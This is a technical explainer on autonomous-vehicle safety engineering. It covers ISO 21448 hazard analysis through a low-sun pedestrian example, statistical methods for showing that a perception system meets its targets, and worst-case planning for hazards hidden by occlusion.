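Hazard analysis (clause 6) begins with the car's behaviour and leaves the causes for later. A car travelling at 20 m/s that fails to brake for a pedestrian could kill her, and nobody is on board to take over, so severity and controllability both get the highest grade. The engineers then set an acceptance criterion, for example at most one such collision per 100 million km.

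Next they search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7). They notice that the image washes out around the sun and record low sun as a potential triggering condition. It stays "potential" until they establish that it can cause the dangerous reaction. They also judge whether the car's response is acceptable. It is not, because detection happens at 25 m and the car needs 39 m.

The engineers could make several design changes (clause 8) to help. They could add a radar, because radars are largely immune to poor illumination (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*). The car would then hit the pedestrian only if the radar or the software that uses it also fell short. Or they could keep the single camera and restrict the car to 15 m/s when the sun is low and ahead. At that speed it stops in 23.6 m, just within the 25 m at which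 it detects her. The standard also includes handing control to a human driver, but that would work poorly here because the driver faces the same sun.

Each change can create new risks. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (2021) lists the blinding of cameras by direct sunlight and "ghosts" in radar measurements as typical sensor limitations. A car that relies on its radar may therefore brake for something that does not exist. The engineers add their changes to the specification and repeat the analysis.

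The engineers then plan the tests and set validation targets (clause 9). Suppose the car faces a low sun for 2% of the kilometres it drives, and a pedestrian steps into its path once per 100,000 km. If the two are independent, they coincide once per 5 million km. Suppose also that the engineers allow one collision per billion km in low sun, which is a tenth of the total permitted risk. The car may then hit the pedestrian in at most one of every 200 such encounters. But the two are probably not independent, because in winter many people walk to school or work when the sun is low. If pedestrians step into the car's path three times as often at that hour, the limit becomes one in 600.

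Engineers test known scenarios (clause 10) by checking sensing, planning and braking separately and then the whole car. They can measure how far away the camera detects a dummy with the sun at various heights, feed the planning software a late detection, and then drive the car at the dummy on a test track at dawn. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe this stage as a search for the boundary between failing and safe behaviour. Midday results cannot replace these tests. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, conclude that meeting a target in one condition is evidence for a second condition only after a test in the second.

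To estimate the risk from unknown scenarios (clause 11), the engineers need tests that they did not design around hazards they already suspect, such as long drives in ordinary traffic or randomised simulations. One wet morning, the car detects a pedestrian late because of a reflection off the road, although the sun is too high for the speed restriction to apply. The scenario is now known, so it moves from area 3 to area 2, and the engineers return to the design. They can use the frequency of such surprises as evidence of how many hazardous scenarios remain unknown.

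Under clause 12, the manufacturer evaluates the whole argument and makes a recommendation before release. Clause 13, which ISO added in 2022 when the full standard replaced the 2019 specification, covers cars in use. For example, a new glass building might reflect the evening sun down a street where the cars had driven safely for a year. No search before release could have found that reflection, so the manufacturer has to monitor the fleet and have a process for resolving what it finds.

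### How engineers find triggering conditions

Experts can start looking for the circumstances that trigger these hazards before any car exists. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, do this with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts model the controllers, sensors, actuators, people and surroundings, then ask which control actions would be unsafe. For the example car, one unsafe action is failing to brake when a pedestrian is in the way. The analysts then work out how the controller could come to treat the road as clear, for example because of a washed-out image. However, STPA gives no probabilities, and Hodge and colleagues note that it can produce a great many scenarios, few of them unusual.

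An ontology, a structured vocabulary of things and their properties, turns such ideas into tests. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (Expósito Jiménez, Winkler and colleagues, 2023) describes each triggering condition by measurable limits. Heavy snow means visibility of at most 500 m, light between 1 and 2,000 lux, and road friction multiplied by 0.8. Night means less than 1 lux. For heavy snow at night, the tool combines the two and keeps the stricter limit on light. It then compares the car's performance with and without the condition to show whether the condition affects performance and at what level the effect begins. Describing low sun would require the sun's height and its bearing relative to the camera, because a vocabulary that records only the amount of light may barely distinguish a bright noon from a blinding sunrise.

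*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) extends the idea by combining operating conditions with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of scenarios. For example, low sun is tested with a left turn and with a lane change. The scenarios include combinations that an expert might not think of, but the method can only combine conditions and behaviours that somebody has already listed.

Recorded data can help experts find a condition that is missing from the list. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021) use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at each node. Experts draw the diagram, for example with occlusion as a cause of missed objects, and the probabilities come from the data. The researchers then search for scenes whose outcomes are improbable given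 the known causes. If a camera repeatedly misses pedestrians who are close and in full view, the diagram lacks a cause. An expert examines those scenes, sees the sun in them, and adds it to the diagram as a cause. If fewer scenes then have improbable outcomes, the addition was probably right.

The test produces many false alarms in scenes with few objects. It flags a scene when the share of surprising objects exceeds the chosen significance level. With a level of 5% and ten independent objects, one surprising object is enough to flag the scene, and chance alone produces at least one 40% of the time. The experts must then sort real causes from coincidences. The method also needs a label for every object that the sensor missed, which an ordinary driving log doesn't contain. Adee and colleagues tried it with two experts on about 20,000 lidar data points, mostly from European highways.

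Fault injection tests a perception system by deliberately corrupting its sensor data. Possenti and colleagues released 94 routines that corrupt recorded camera, lidar and radar data at four levels of severity and label each altered frame. They assign hardware, calibration and software problems to ISO 26262 and environmental interference to ISO 21448, and observe that the two kinds of problem often interact. A slightly worn lens, for instance, might make glare worse. If an engineer adds glare to a midday image of a pedestrian, only the glare differs between the two versions, so it must cause any difference in detection. However, these routines imitate symptoms, and a bright patch painted over an image may not affect a network the way real sunlight in a lens does.

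How much disturbance is acceptable depends on the situation. *When and How Severely* (2026) added noise to the sensor input of driving models and found that a single limit for all scenarios was stricter than necessary in four out of six. Two disturbances that caused the same average error in the car's path could also carry different risks, because one caused severe errors more often. An entry that reads only "low sun" is therefore too coarse, since the same glare may matter far more at a crossing than on an empty motorway.

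Language models can now propose the scenarios. In the system that Hodge and colleagues built, one model takes the requirements and descriptions of an autonomous system and its surroundings and generates test scenarios, another critiques them, and a simulator runs them. The system then generates more scenarios, either similar to those that caused trouble or of a new kind, and groups the failures to identify what triggered them. It runs on a laptop and found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods did. A language model can suggest sunrise glare unprompted because its training text describes it, but the simulator must also reproduce the glare, since the car will pass the test if its simulated camera never saturates.

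### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for trained components

ISO 21448 applies to the whole driving function. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to the function's trained components. It leaves vehicle-level hazard analysis to those two standards and covers requirements for the trained model, data, testing, monitoring and reapproval after retraining.

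The most distinctive addition is a separate safety analysis for data. If a network must detect pedestrians against a low sun, its dataset must contain enough correctly labelled images of them. Annotators can also miss a person in the glare, and the network would then learn to ignore her. Patel and Jung point to another useful rule, that developers whose model meets its safety requirements in only part of its input space must report this to the team responsible for the larger system. That team can then limit the car's speed, which the developers of a detector cannot do.

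ISO says the technology is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so manufacturers have to choose their own figures, which can easily conflict. For a model that checks whether the car is inside its operational design domain, Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. They also require at least five results a second, or 180,000 in ten hours, of which 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 to be wrong. The two error limits are compatible only if the ten-hour limit takes precedence, or if a long run of errors counts as one.

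### Current editions and legal standing

As of December 2026, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still in force and a new edition is in preparation. A 12-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, the guidelines to the series, opened on 14 October. The draft still excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so ISO 21448 will still be needed to fill that gap.

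The current edition of ISO 21448 is the first, published in June 2022. Study of a working draft for the second edition began on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The draft's stated scope is the same as the first edition's.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less formal than an International Standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. On 7 October, ISO registered two parts of a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and concepts, and Part 2 covers general requirements.

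Compliance with all three ISO documents is voluntary unless a law or a supplier's contract with a car maker requires it. UNECE's detection distances for lane-keeping systems, by contrast, are part of a regulation.

### Can a manufacturer allow for conditions that nobody knows?

The main objection to this approach is that its search can never be complete. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, who build tools for the search, write that the real world has infinitely many triggering conditions. Adee and colleagues add that new ones can emerge even if the original set was sufficient. No car could therefore comply with ISO 21448 if the standard required a full list.

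Car safety practice requires manufacturers to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which they can do without listing every hazard. Engineers can estimate how often something happens without knowing why. If test cars cover 10 million km and miss 20 pedestrians for reasons that nobody foresaw, the rate of misses from unforeseen causes is roughly two per million km. The estimate holds only if later driving resembles the tests, and a rare but deadly condition may not appear in them. Still, the possibility of undiscovered hazards disproves only a claim to have found them all, which a manufacturer need not make.

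Engineers can also design for the effects of conditions they have not thought of. Sun, fog and dirt on the lens all shorten the distance at which a camera detects people. A car can keep measuring this distance and slow down when it shrinks, without identifying the cause. This works for any condition whose effect the car can measure, but not for one that leaves the image sharp while causing the network to give a wrong output with high confidence.

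Field monitoring is the weaker part of the reply. It reveals a condition only after cars have met it on public roads, which puts other road users at risk. It also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and if a car passes close to a pedestrian its camera never detected, its log contains no record of the pedestrian. To find low-sun failures in the field, a manufacturer needs a second record, like the one from the school buses' cameras in Austin. The second record must come from a sensor the sun does not dazzle, such as a radar or a camera facing the other way.

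## How much evidence shows that a perception system meets its target?

To show that a car's remaining risk is acceptable, a manufacturer has to set a limit on crashes for the whole car and decide what share of that limit to allow for perception errors. It then needs enough recorded driving to show that the detector stays within that share. Limits strict enough for public roads usually require more recorded driving than the well-known public datasets contain.

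### From crashes to missed objects

Failing to detect the car ahead does no harm if that car is pulling away. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, therefore calculate the collision rate on motorways as a product:

collision rate = rate of severe misses × share of time in a dangerous situation

A severe miss is a detection failure that could lead to serious or fatal injuries. A situation is dangerous if the car ahead is braking, or if the gap to it would close within 5 s. In drone recordings of German motorways, cars were in such situations about 20% of the time. Human drivers there have roughly one severe accident per 130,000 hours. If the limit for an automated car is one severe accident per million hours, its detector may have one severe miss per 200,000 hours, because only about one in five of those misses would happen in a dangerous situation. This assumes that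 misses are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere, which may not hold if a braking queue throws up spray.

Oboril and colleagues also estimated a collision rate from the measured errors of PointPillars, a network that detects objects in lidar scans. In 1.4 hours of recordings, it had three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in all (a frame is one scan or one camera image). On the worst-case assumption that every missed car was stationary, they estimated one severe collision every 25 minutes. This estimate counts each missed frame as a separate error. If the three misses count as three events, the rate falls to one collision every 2.4 hours. Their model ignores how long a miss lasts, which they acknowledge as a weakness.

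Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, account for how long misses last. They multiply three factors: how often a situation arises, how often the detector misses enough frames in it to be dangerous, and how often such misses end in a crash. In their example, a car using PointPillars approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h and receives ten lidar frames a second. Its software stops tracking the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and the car can then delay braking for almost another half second, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames.

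In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of frames, and Salay and colleagues used 6.7% as a cautious upper limit. If the misses are independent, 14 or more of them occur in one approach in 87,000. For crowded scenes, they had only 67 frames. The detector missed the vehicle in 4.5% of these, but with so few frames the upper limit was 11%, which raises the estimate to one approach in 490. Most of the calculated risk came from this lack of data.

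The assumption of independence matters even more. Salay and colleagues concede that if a detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. Suppose the 6.7% came entirely from one vehicle in 15 that the detector never registers. The detector's score per frame would be the same, but the car would fail to brake for one stopped vehicle in 15 rather than one in 87,000.

### Errors that matter more than others

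Developers usually score detectors by average precision, which combines the share of reported objects that exist with the share of existing objects that the detector reports. Neither share depends on where an object is. A missed pedestrian in the car's path therefore costs as much as a missed parked car far away. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, propose scoring a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake for it. For an object standing still, this is the stopping formula solved for the braking rate:

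a = v²/(2(d − v t))

A car travelling at 20 m/s with a half-second delay before braking has to brake at 4 m/s² to stop in time if it first detects a pedestrian at 60 m. If it first detects her at 25 m, it would need 13 m/s², which is more than its tyres can deliver. Kaul and colleagues add up the speed the car would lose by braking for phantom objects.

On two public collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the method's thresholds for a critical error. The new scores can also reverse the ranking of two systems. On nuScenes, one system reported fewer phantom cars than another (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and would have slowed the car about 50% more in total. However, the method doesn't use a lane map, and about 90% of the missed cars it marked as critical on nuScenes were outside the recording car's path. Kaul and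 colleagues recommend it for finding errors worth examining, not for certifying a detector.

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) presents a stricter score. In one street scene, a detector reported five of nine objects and made no false detections. Its precision was 100%, but its safety score was zero because one of the objects it missed was a cyclist in danger. Scores like this need labels for danger as well as position. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduces a dataset with labels for how necessary it is to perceive each object, given the object's motion.

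An overall detection rate can also hide poor performance in a rare condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a camera detector on 24,650 labelled people in road scenes. The detector found 65% of them overall, 65% in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights and 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. If it had missed all 22, the overall rate would still have been 65%. Even if those 22 cases are independent, they are consistent with a true detection rate in that fog of about 8% to 45%.

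### Three thousand recordings without a failure

Suppose engineers want to show that a detector fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a pedestrian. They record n encounters, each as a separate sequence (a continuous recording), and the detector passes them all. How large must n be?

If the true failure rate is p and the sequences are independent, one sequence passes with probability 1 − p and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is convincing only if a detector at the limit would rarely produce one. Let δ be the largest probability of such a lucky result that the engineers will accept. They need

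(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.9957/0.0010005, or 2,995 sequences. For small p the answer is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Other limits give:

| Failure rate to rule out | Sequences for 95% confidence | Sequences for 99% confidence |
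|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 200 | 598 | 919 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the required confidence adds little testing, but a stricter limit adds much more. Showing that a system meets the limit of one in 200 from the low-sun example takes 598 encounters, all in low sun. Showing that it meets a limit of one severe miss per 200,000 hours on the motorway takes about 600,000 hours without a severe miss.

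The 95% confidence level means that a detector failing at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular detector has a 95% probability of being safe. The zero-failure test also uses the minimum number of sequences, and a detector that is better than required can easily fail it. A detector that fails once in 2,000 encounters, half the allowed rate of one in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 sequences without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail no more than about once in 28,000 encounters. If the engineers decide in advance to allow one failure, they need about 4,700 sequences for the same confidence.

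### Why frames do not count one by one

A lidar that scans ten times a second produces 2,995 frames in just under five minutes. Those frames are not enough to show a failure rate below one in 1,000, because they are not independent. Consecutive frames show the same pedestrian in the same coat and the same light. If the detector finds her in one frame, it will probably find her in the next, so the second success adds little evidence.

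The labelled frames of nuScenes are half a second apart, in scenes of about 20 s, so 2,995 of them fill only 75 scenes. If each scene has m frames and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then n frames are equivalent to about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating an average. With m = 40 and ρ = 0.5, the 2,995 frames are equivalent to about 146. Different scenes may also be related, because some come from one longer drive and share its vehicle, day and weather, as Patel and Jung point out.

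### Setting a margin by conformal calibration

Besides testing whether a fixed detector passes or fails, engineers can use data to choose a setting, such as the margin to subtract from an estimated gap to a pedestrian. Conformal calibration finds that margin from examples that the network did not train on.

Suppose the engineers have 19 recorded drives and accept a 10% chance that the margin is too small on the next one.

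1. For each drive, they find the largest amount by which the network overestimated a gap. This is the drive's score.
2. They sort the 19 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They calculate (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 18 and take the 18th score, say 3.0 m, as the margin. With n drives and an accepted error rate ε, the position is (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

The argument for this rule doesn't depend on how the network works. If all 20 drives are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then the new drive's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. It exceeds the 18th calibration score only if it ranks 19th or 20th, and the probability of that is 2/20, or 10%.

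That 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 drives the engineers might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives a margin that is too small. For a limit of one in 1,000, 999 drives are enough to meet the limit on average if the engineers use the largest score as the margin. To be 95% confident that their own margin meets the limit, they need the largest of 2,995 scores, the same number as in the zero-failure bound.

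In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a four-legged robot that walks between chairs. For each of 400 environments, they calculated how much the detector's boxes had to grow to enclose every chair completely. They then enlarged all boxes by an amount that ranked high among the 400. Each environment counted as one example, however many images the robot took in it.

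### Learn then Test

Some settings involve a trade-off that a single margin can't capture. A detector can attach an uncertainty to each object it reports, and the car can ignore reports whose uncertainty is above a threshold. This removes phantom detections but also some real objects. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test.

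Suppose the engineers have 500 independent sequences and want an average of at most 10% of the accepted detections in a sequence to be wrong. They tolerate a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that breaks this limit.

1. They list candidate thresholds in advance, from strict to loose.
2. For each one, they assume that the true share of wrong detections is above 10% and calculate a p-value, which limits the chance of a sample this good under that assumption. A simple formula, which *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) uses, is exp(−2n(α − r)²), where α is the limit and r is the share in the sample, if r is below α.
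3. They go down the list while the p-value is at most 0.05, stop at the first failure, and use the last threshold that passed.

| Highest uncertainty accepted | Wrong detections in the sample | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.0003 | Passes |
| 0.2 | 3% | 0.007 | Passes |
| 0.3 | 4% | 0.027 | Passes |
| 0.4 | 6% | 0.20 | Fails, so testing stops |

The engineers choose 0.3. At 0.4, the sample share of 6% is also below the limit, but 500 sequences are too few to rule out a true share above 10%. The fixed order also helps, because if the engineers picked the best of four results, they would have to divide the 5% by four to allow for luck, and 0.3 would no longer pass.

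The simple formula requires more data than necessary when errors are rare. With a limit of one in 1,000 and no errors in the sample, it requires about 1.5 million sequences. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a sharper p-value, which is at most (1 − α)ⁿ for a sample with no errors, so 2,995 sequences are again enough.

### When the new data are different

Conformal calibration requires new cases to be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Learn then Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that all cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Neither method guarantees anything about a condition that is rare or missing in the data, because both limit only the overall error rate.

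Rain and distance change what the sensor receives. *When Environments Shift* (2026) says that changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms also invalidate a calibration. Engineers can reweight the calibration examples if they know how much more common each kind of scene will be in the new conditions. But *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these ratios are hard to evaluate for high-dimensional data such as images, and no weighting helps if the calibration data contain no rain.

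The car's own behaviour can also change the data. Once Dixit and colleagues enlarge the boxes, their robot takes a different route and views the chairs from new angles, where the detector may be worse. Other people react too, so pedestrians may step out sooner if a car starts to brake earlier at crossings. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes how a new policy changes the data, and recalibrating on the new data changes the policy again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) proposes collecting data under the new controller and recalibrating repeatedly until the results settle.

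Dixit and colleagues calibrate on the worst viewpoint in each room, so their guarantee doesn't depend on the robot's route. In 100 simulated test rooms, the rate of missed obstacles stayed within every limit they tried, but it exceeded every limit when they calibrated on an average over viewpoints. They checked only a fixed sample of viewpoints, and the chairs did not move. Rain would still break the guarantee because it changes the environment.

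### From near to far and from clear weather to rain

Patel and Jung tested what happens when a threshold set under one condition is used under another. They trained four copies of PointPillars on each of two datasets, nuScenes and KITTI, and merged the four outputs into one list of detected cars. They measured uncertainty by how much the copies' estimates of a car's position and size differed, and separately by how low their confidence scores were for the car's existence. The target was a limit on the share of accepted detections that were wrong, averaged over frames.

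They selected a threshold in one condition with Learn then Test, kept it unchanged in another, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. Three outcomes are possible:

- The target is applicable in the new condition if the whole interval is at or below the limit.
- It is not applicable if the whole interval is above the limit.
- It is not determined if the interval includes values on both sides.

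Before looking at any outcome, they fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, plus looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration. They repeated everything with five random divisions of the data.

When counted by frame, 168 of the 240 outcomes were decisive. At the 1% limit, a threshold based on disagreement between the copies failed in all five divisions when it moved from nuScenes to KITTI, which also changed the trained detector. It failed in one or three of the five after some changes of distance, and in none after a change of weather. At the 10% limit, thresholds for at least one kind of uncertainty failed in at least four of the five divisions when moved from near to far or from clear weather to rain. Thresholds moved in the opposite directions, into the easier condition, always succeeded.

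Meeting the 1% target was of little use, because the thresholds that met it accepted at most 29% of the correct detections. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, so a system can meet the target by ignoring almost every car. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects.

When outcomes were counted by sequence, only 5 of the 240 were decisive, all successes at the 10% limit. The 1% limit requires at least 299 independent sequences to select a threshold and another 368 to test it, but the nuScenes validation set has only 150 scenes. KITTI left only 20 to 22 drives for selection, too few for any of the five limits. Patel and Jung consider counting by sequence correct, so their data don't show whether the thresholds stay within the target limits in the new conditions. The failures counted by frame are still a useful warning. They persisted when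 no recording contributed frames to both selection and testing, although this separation doesn't make the frames within a recording independent.

Researchers often judge an uncertainty measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Change of condition | AUROC | Wrong detections before any rejection |
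|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 to 0.845 | 34% to 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 to 0.655 | 19% to 51% |
| Clear weather to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 to 0.856 | 33% to 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 to 0.905 | 35% to 55% |

AUROC fell with distance but rose slightly in rain, because it measures only how well uncertainty ranks wrong detections above correct ones, not how many detections are wrong. If a threshold accepts 80% of correct detections and 20% of wrong ones in any weather, 11% of accepted detections are wrong when 33% of all detections are wrong, and 15% when 42% are, even though the ranking is equally good. In Patel and Jung's data, the average share of accepted detections that were wrong in each frame rose from 9% to 17%, partly because wrong detections were also spread differently over the frames. The ranking was much better on KITTI than on the other dataset,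 but both correct and wrong detections had lower uncertainty there, so the old threshold accepted too many wrong ones.

The rain result comes from 24 scenes, which also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not be the cause. The nuScenes detector matched only 40% of the labelled cars.

### One noise limit for every manoeuvre

A pooled limit can also be too strict, as *When and How Severely* found for sensor noise. Its two researchers, both at NVIDIA, tested Alpamayo R1, a model that turns camera images into a planned path and a short written explanation of it. They added random noise to the images of 1,996 real driving clips, with a standard deviation of 10, 30, 50 or 70. A noise level was safe if the average error of the path stayed less than 15% above its value on clean images. Over all clips the highest safe level was 50, but the results by manoeuvre varied:

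| Manoeuvre | Clips | Highest safe noise | 95% interval | Severe share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane | 213 | 50 | 10 to 70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30 to 70 | 3.0% |
| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30 to 70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50 to 70 | 8.8% |
| Edging right within the lane | 7 | 30 | 30 to 70 | 13.6% |

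The last column covers all cases in which noise, darkening, brightening or artificial fog changed the model's explanation. It gives the share of those cases in the two groups with the largest changes of path. The manoeuvres that tolerated the most noise did not have the mildest failures. The model rarely went wrong at a stop signal, but a switch from stopping to driving on changes the path drastically. A single noise limit does not account for the severity of failures, and it may be too loose for edging right, where a few centimetres matter.

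The differences between the noise limits are much less certain than the table suggests. Every interval reaches 70, and among the clips with a classified manoeuvre, the pooled limit is 50 instead of 70 because the average error at 70 was 2.214 m, just above the 2.209 m allowance. The 15% rule also allows about 0.5 m of extra error in a right turn but only 0.2 m when keeping lane, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers did not measure collisions, so "severe" describes only the size of the deviation.

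If each condition has its own limit, each needs its own evidence. Patel and Jung note that a safety argument that relies on several results must divide the accepted error probability among them. With 20 conditions, a limit of one in 1,000 for each and 95% confidence overall, each condition needs 5,989 clean sequences, or about 120,000 in total. At 20 s each, that is only about 670 hours of recordings. Finding nearly 6,000 unrelated encounters in fog at dawn and labelling everyone the detector might have missed is harder than recording for that long.

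## How can an agent avoid hazards it cannot yet see?

A detector cannot detect a vehicle until a signal from the vehicle reaches a sensor. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three collisions, all from Waymo's reports to NHTSA, in which another vehicle hid a road user from a driverless taxi. In San Francisco, a city bus hid a passenger car at an intersection in October 2023, and a delivery truck hid a cyclist in February 2024. Two months later in Phoenix, an SUV stopped in the next lane hid a car turning left across the taxi's path. The injuries were minor, and the other road users also failed to avoid the collisions.

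Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* that a network cannot learn to connect a dangerous object with a safe action if the object never appears in its input. More training does not remove this problem. The car can still change its speed and position on the road, and it can use what it detected a moment ago.

### Speed, position and memory

On a straight road with a hill crest, the agent only needs to keep its required detection distance shorter than the stretch of road it can see. Someone who runs out from the side is harder to allow for because they may first appear only a few metres ahead.

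Suppose a child runs out between parked cars at u = 3 m/s, and the car passes them with a clearance of c. She reaches its path c/u seconds after she comes into view. If the car has to be standing still by then, the delay t and the braking time v/a must both fit into that interval, so

v ≤ a(c/u − t)

An agent that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay can safely travel at up to 1.2 m/s, slower than a walk, when it is 2 m from the parked cars. At 1.5 m, no speed is low enough to be safe. If the road is wide enough for the agent to move out to 3 m, it can travel 2.3 m/s faster than at 2 m, at 3.5 m/s (13 km/h).

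Some planners also move the car sideways to see round an obstacle. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) object that expert drivers usually keep to their path at a blind intersection, and that swerving for a better view makes a car's driving less consistent. Roadside sensors or other vehicles could radio the car about what is round the corner, though Wang and colleagues doubt that such links can cover every occlusion.

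Memory helps an agent rule out some hidden hazards because road users need time to move. If a car saw 40 m of empty side street one second ago, and nobody there drives faster than 10 m/s, the nearest 30 m are still empty even if a lorry now blocks the view.

### Keeping track of everything that could be there

The worst-case method turns this reasoning into a calculation that the car repeats several times a second. It uses reachable sets, each of which contains every state (a position and a speed) that a road user could reach within a given time.

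1. The software assumes that every region it cannot see contains road users, at every position and every permitted speed.
2. It grows this set by adding everywhere those road users could get to during the next time step.
3. It removes the places that the sensors now show to be empty.
4. It accepts a plan only if the car could still switch to a safe fallback, usually full braking, whatever the remaining possibilities turn out to be.

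Let H be the set of possible hidden states and S the states of the road users in view. R(X) stands for every state that a road user can reach in one time step from some state in X, and V′ for the states that will lie in the car's field of view after that step. The new hidden set H′ is then

H′ = R(H ∪ S) \ V′

The union H ∪ S is there because a visible cyclist can ride behind a bus and become hidden. The backslash means "without". For the fallback, let F(τ) be the patch of road that the car would cover at time τ, and O(τ) all the road that anyone, seen or unseen, could cover at that time. The fallback is safe if

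F(τ) ∩ O(τ) = ∅ for every τ until the car has stopped

In words, the two patches never overlap. The calculation doesn't need to know whether anyone is there or how likely that is.

For example, a car drives at 8 m/s (29 km/h) towards a side street 22 m ahead, where traffic may travel at up to 10 m/s. The car sees that the first 40 m of the side street are empty, so H contains only vehicles beyond 40 m. A lorry then draws level in the next lane and blocks the view for 1.5 s. By the end of that time, the nearest hidden vehicle could be 25 m from the crossing, and the car is 10 m from it.

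The car can still stop, because braking from 8 m/s takes 8.6 m, including a half-second delay. It can also drive on, because it would clear the crossing in 2.4 s and the nearest possible vehicle would take at least 2.5 s to arrive. The 2.4 s covers the remaining 10 m, the 4 m width of the lane and the car's own 5 m length. A car without memory would have to assume that a vehicle might be right behind the lorry, and would have to start braking within 0.2 s. If the car with memory had seen only 35 m down the street on its first look, the hidden vehicle could arrive 0.4 s too early, and that car would have to brake as well.

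The method can also stop a car completely. If a wall hides the side street until the front of the car is in the crossing, no plan that enters the crossing has a safe fallback. Wang and colleagues note that a vehicle that requires certainty may be unable to move until it has seen the whole hidden area. Human drivers creep forward and rely on others to make room. A planner can do the same only if its rules let it assume that other drivers will make room.

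### Planning for the good case with the bad case covered

Engineers often have an ordinary planner propose the fastest comfortable path, then apply the worst-case check as a separate safety filter. The filter prevents collisions, but the ride is bad, as Nyberg and colleagues show with a simulated car approaching a crest.

The car's target speed is 15 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s² and replans every 0.2 s, so its fallback of braking to a stop needs 25.5 m from that speed: 3 m before it brakes and 22.5 m while braking. The car can see 50 m ahead at first, but this distance shrinks to 15 m as it nears the crest. The highest speed from which it can stop within 15 m is 11.3 m/s, so any safe planner has to slow the car by nearly 4 m/s before then.

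A planner that does not account for its filter has no incentive to slow down early. It holds its speed for about two seconds, until the last moment when full braking is still enough, and the filter then brakes hard whether or not anything lies beyond the crest. If the road is clear, the planner accelerates rapidly as soon as the filter releases it, and the filter soon restricts it again.

Nyberg and colleagues instead build the check into the planning. Every 0.2 s, their planner grows a tree of possible speed profiles that reaches 5 s ahead in five levels. From each state that it has kept, it samples 128 ways of continuing. A continuation survives if it meets two conditions:

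- Hope: it avoids all visible traffic, assuming that this traffic moves as predicted and that nobody emerges from the hidden area.
- Prepare: when it ends, the car can still brake to a stop without hitting anyone who might emerge.

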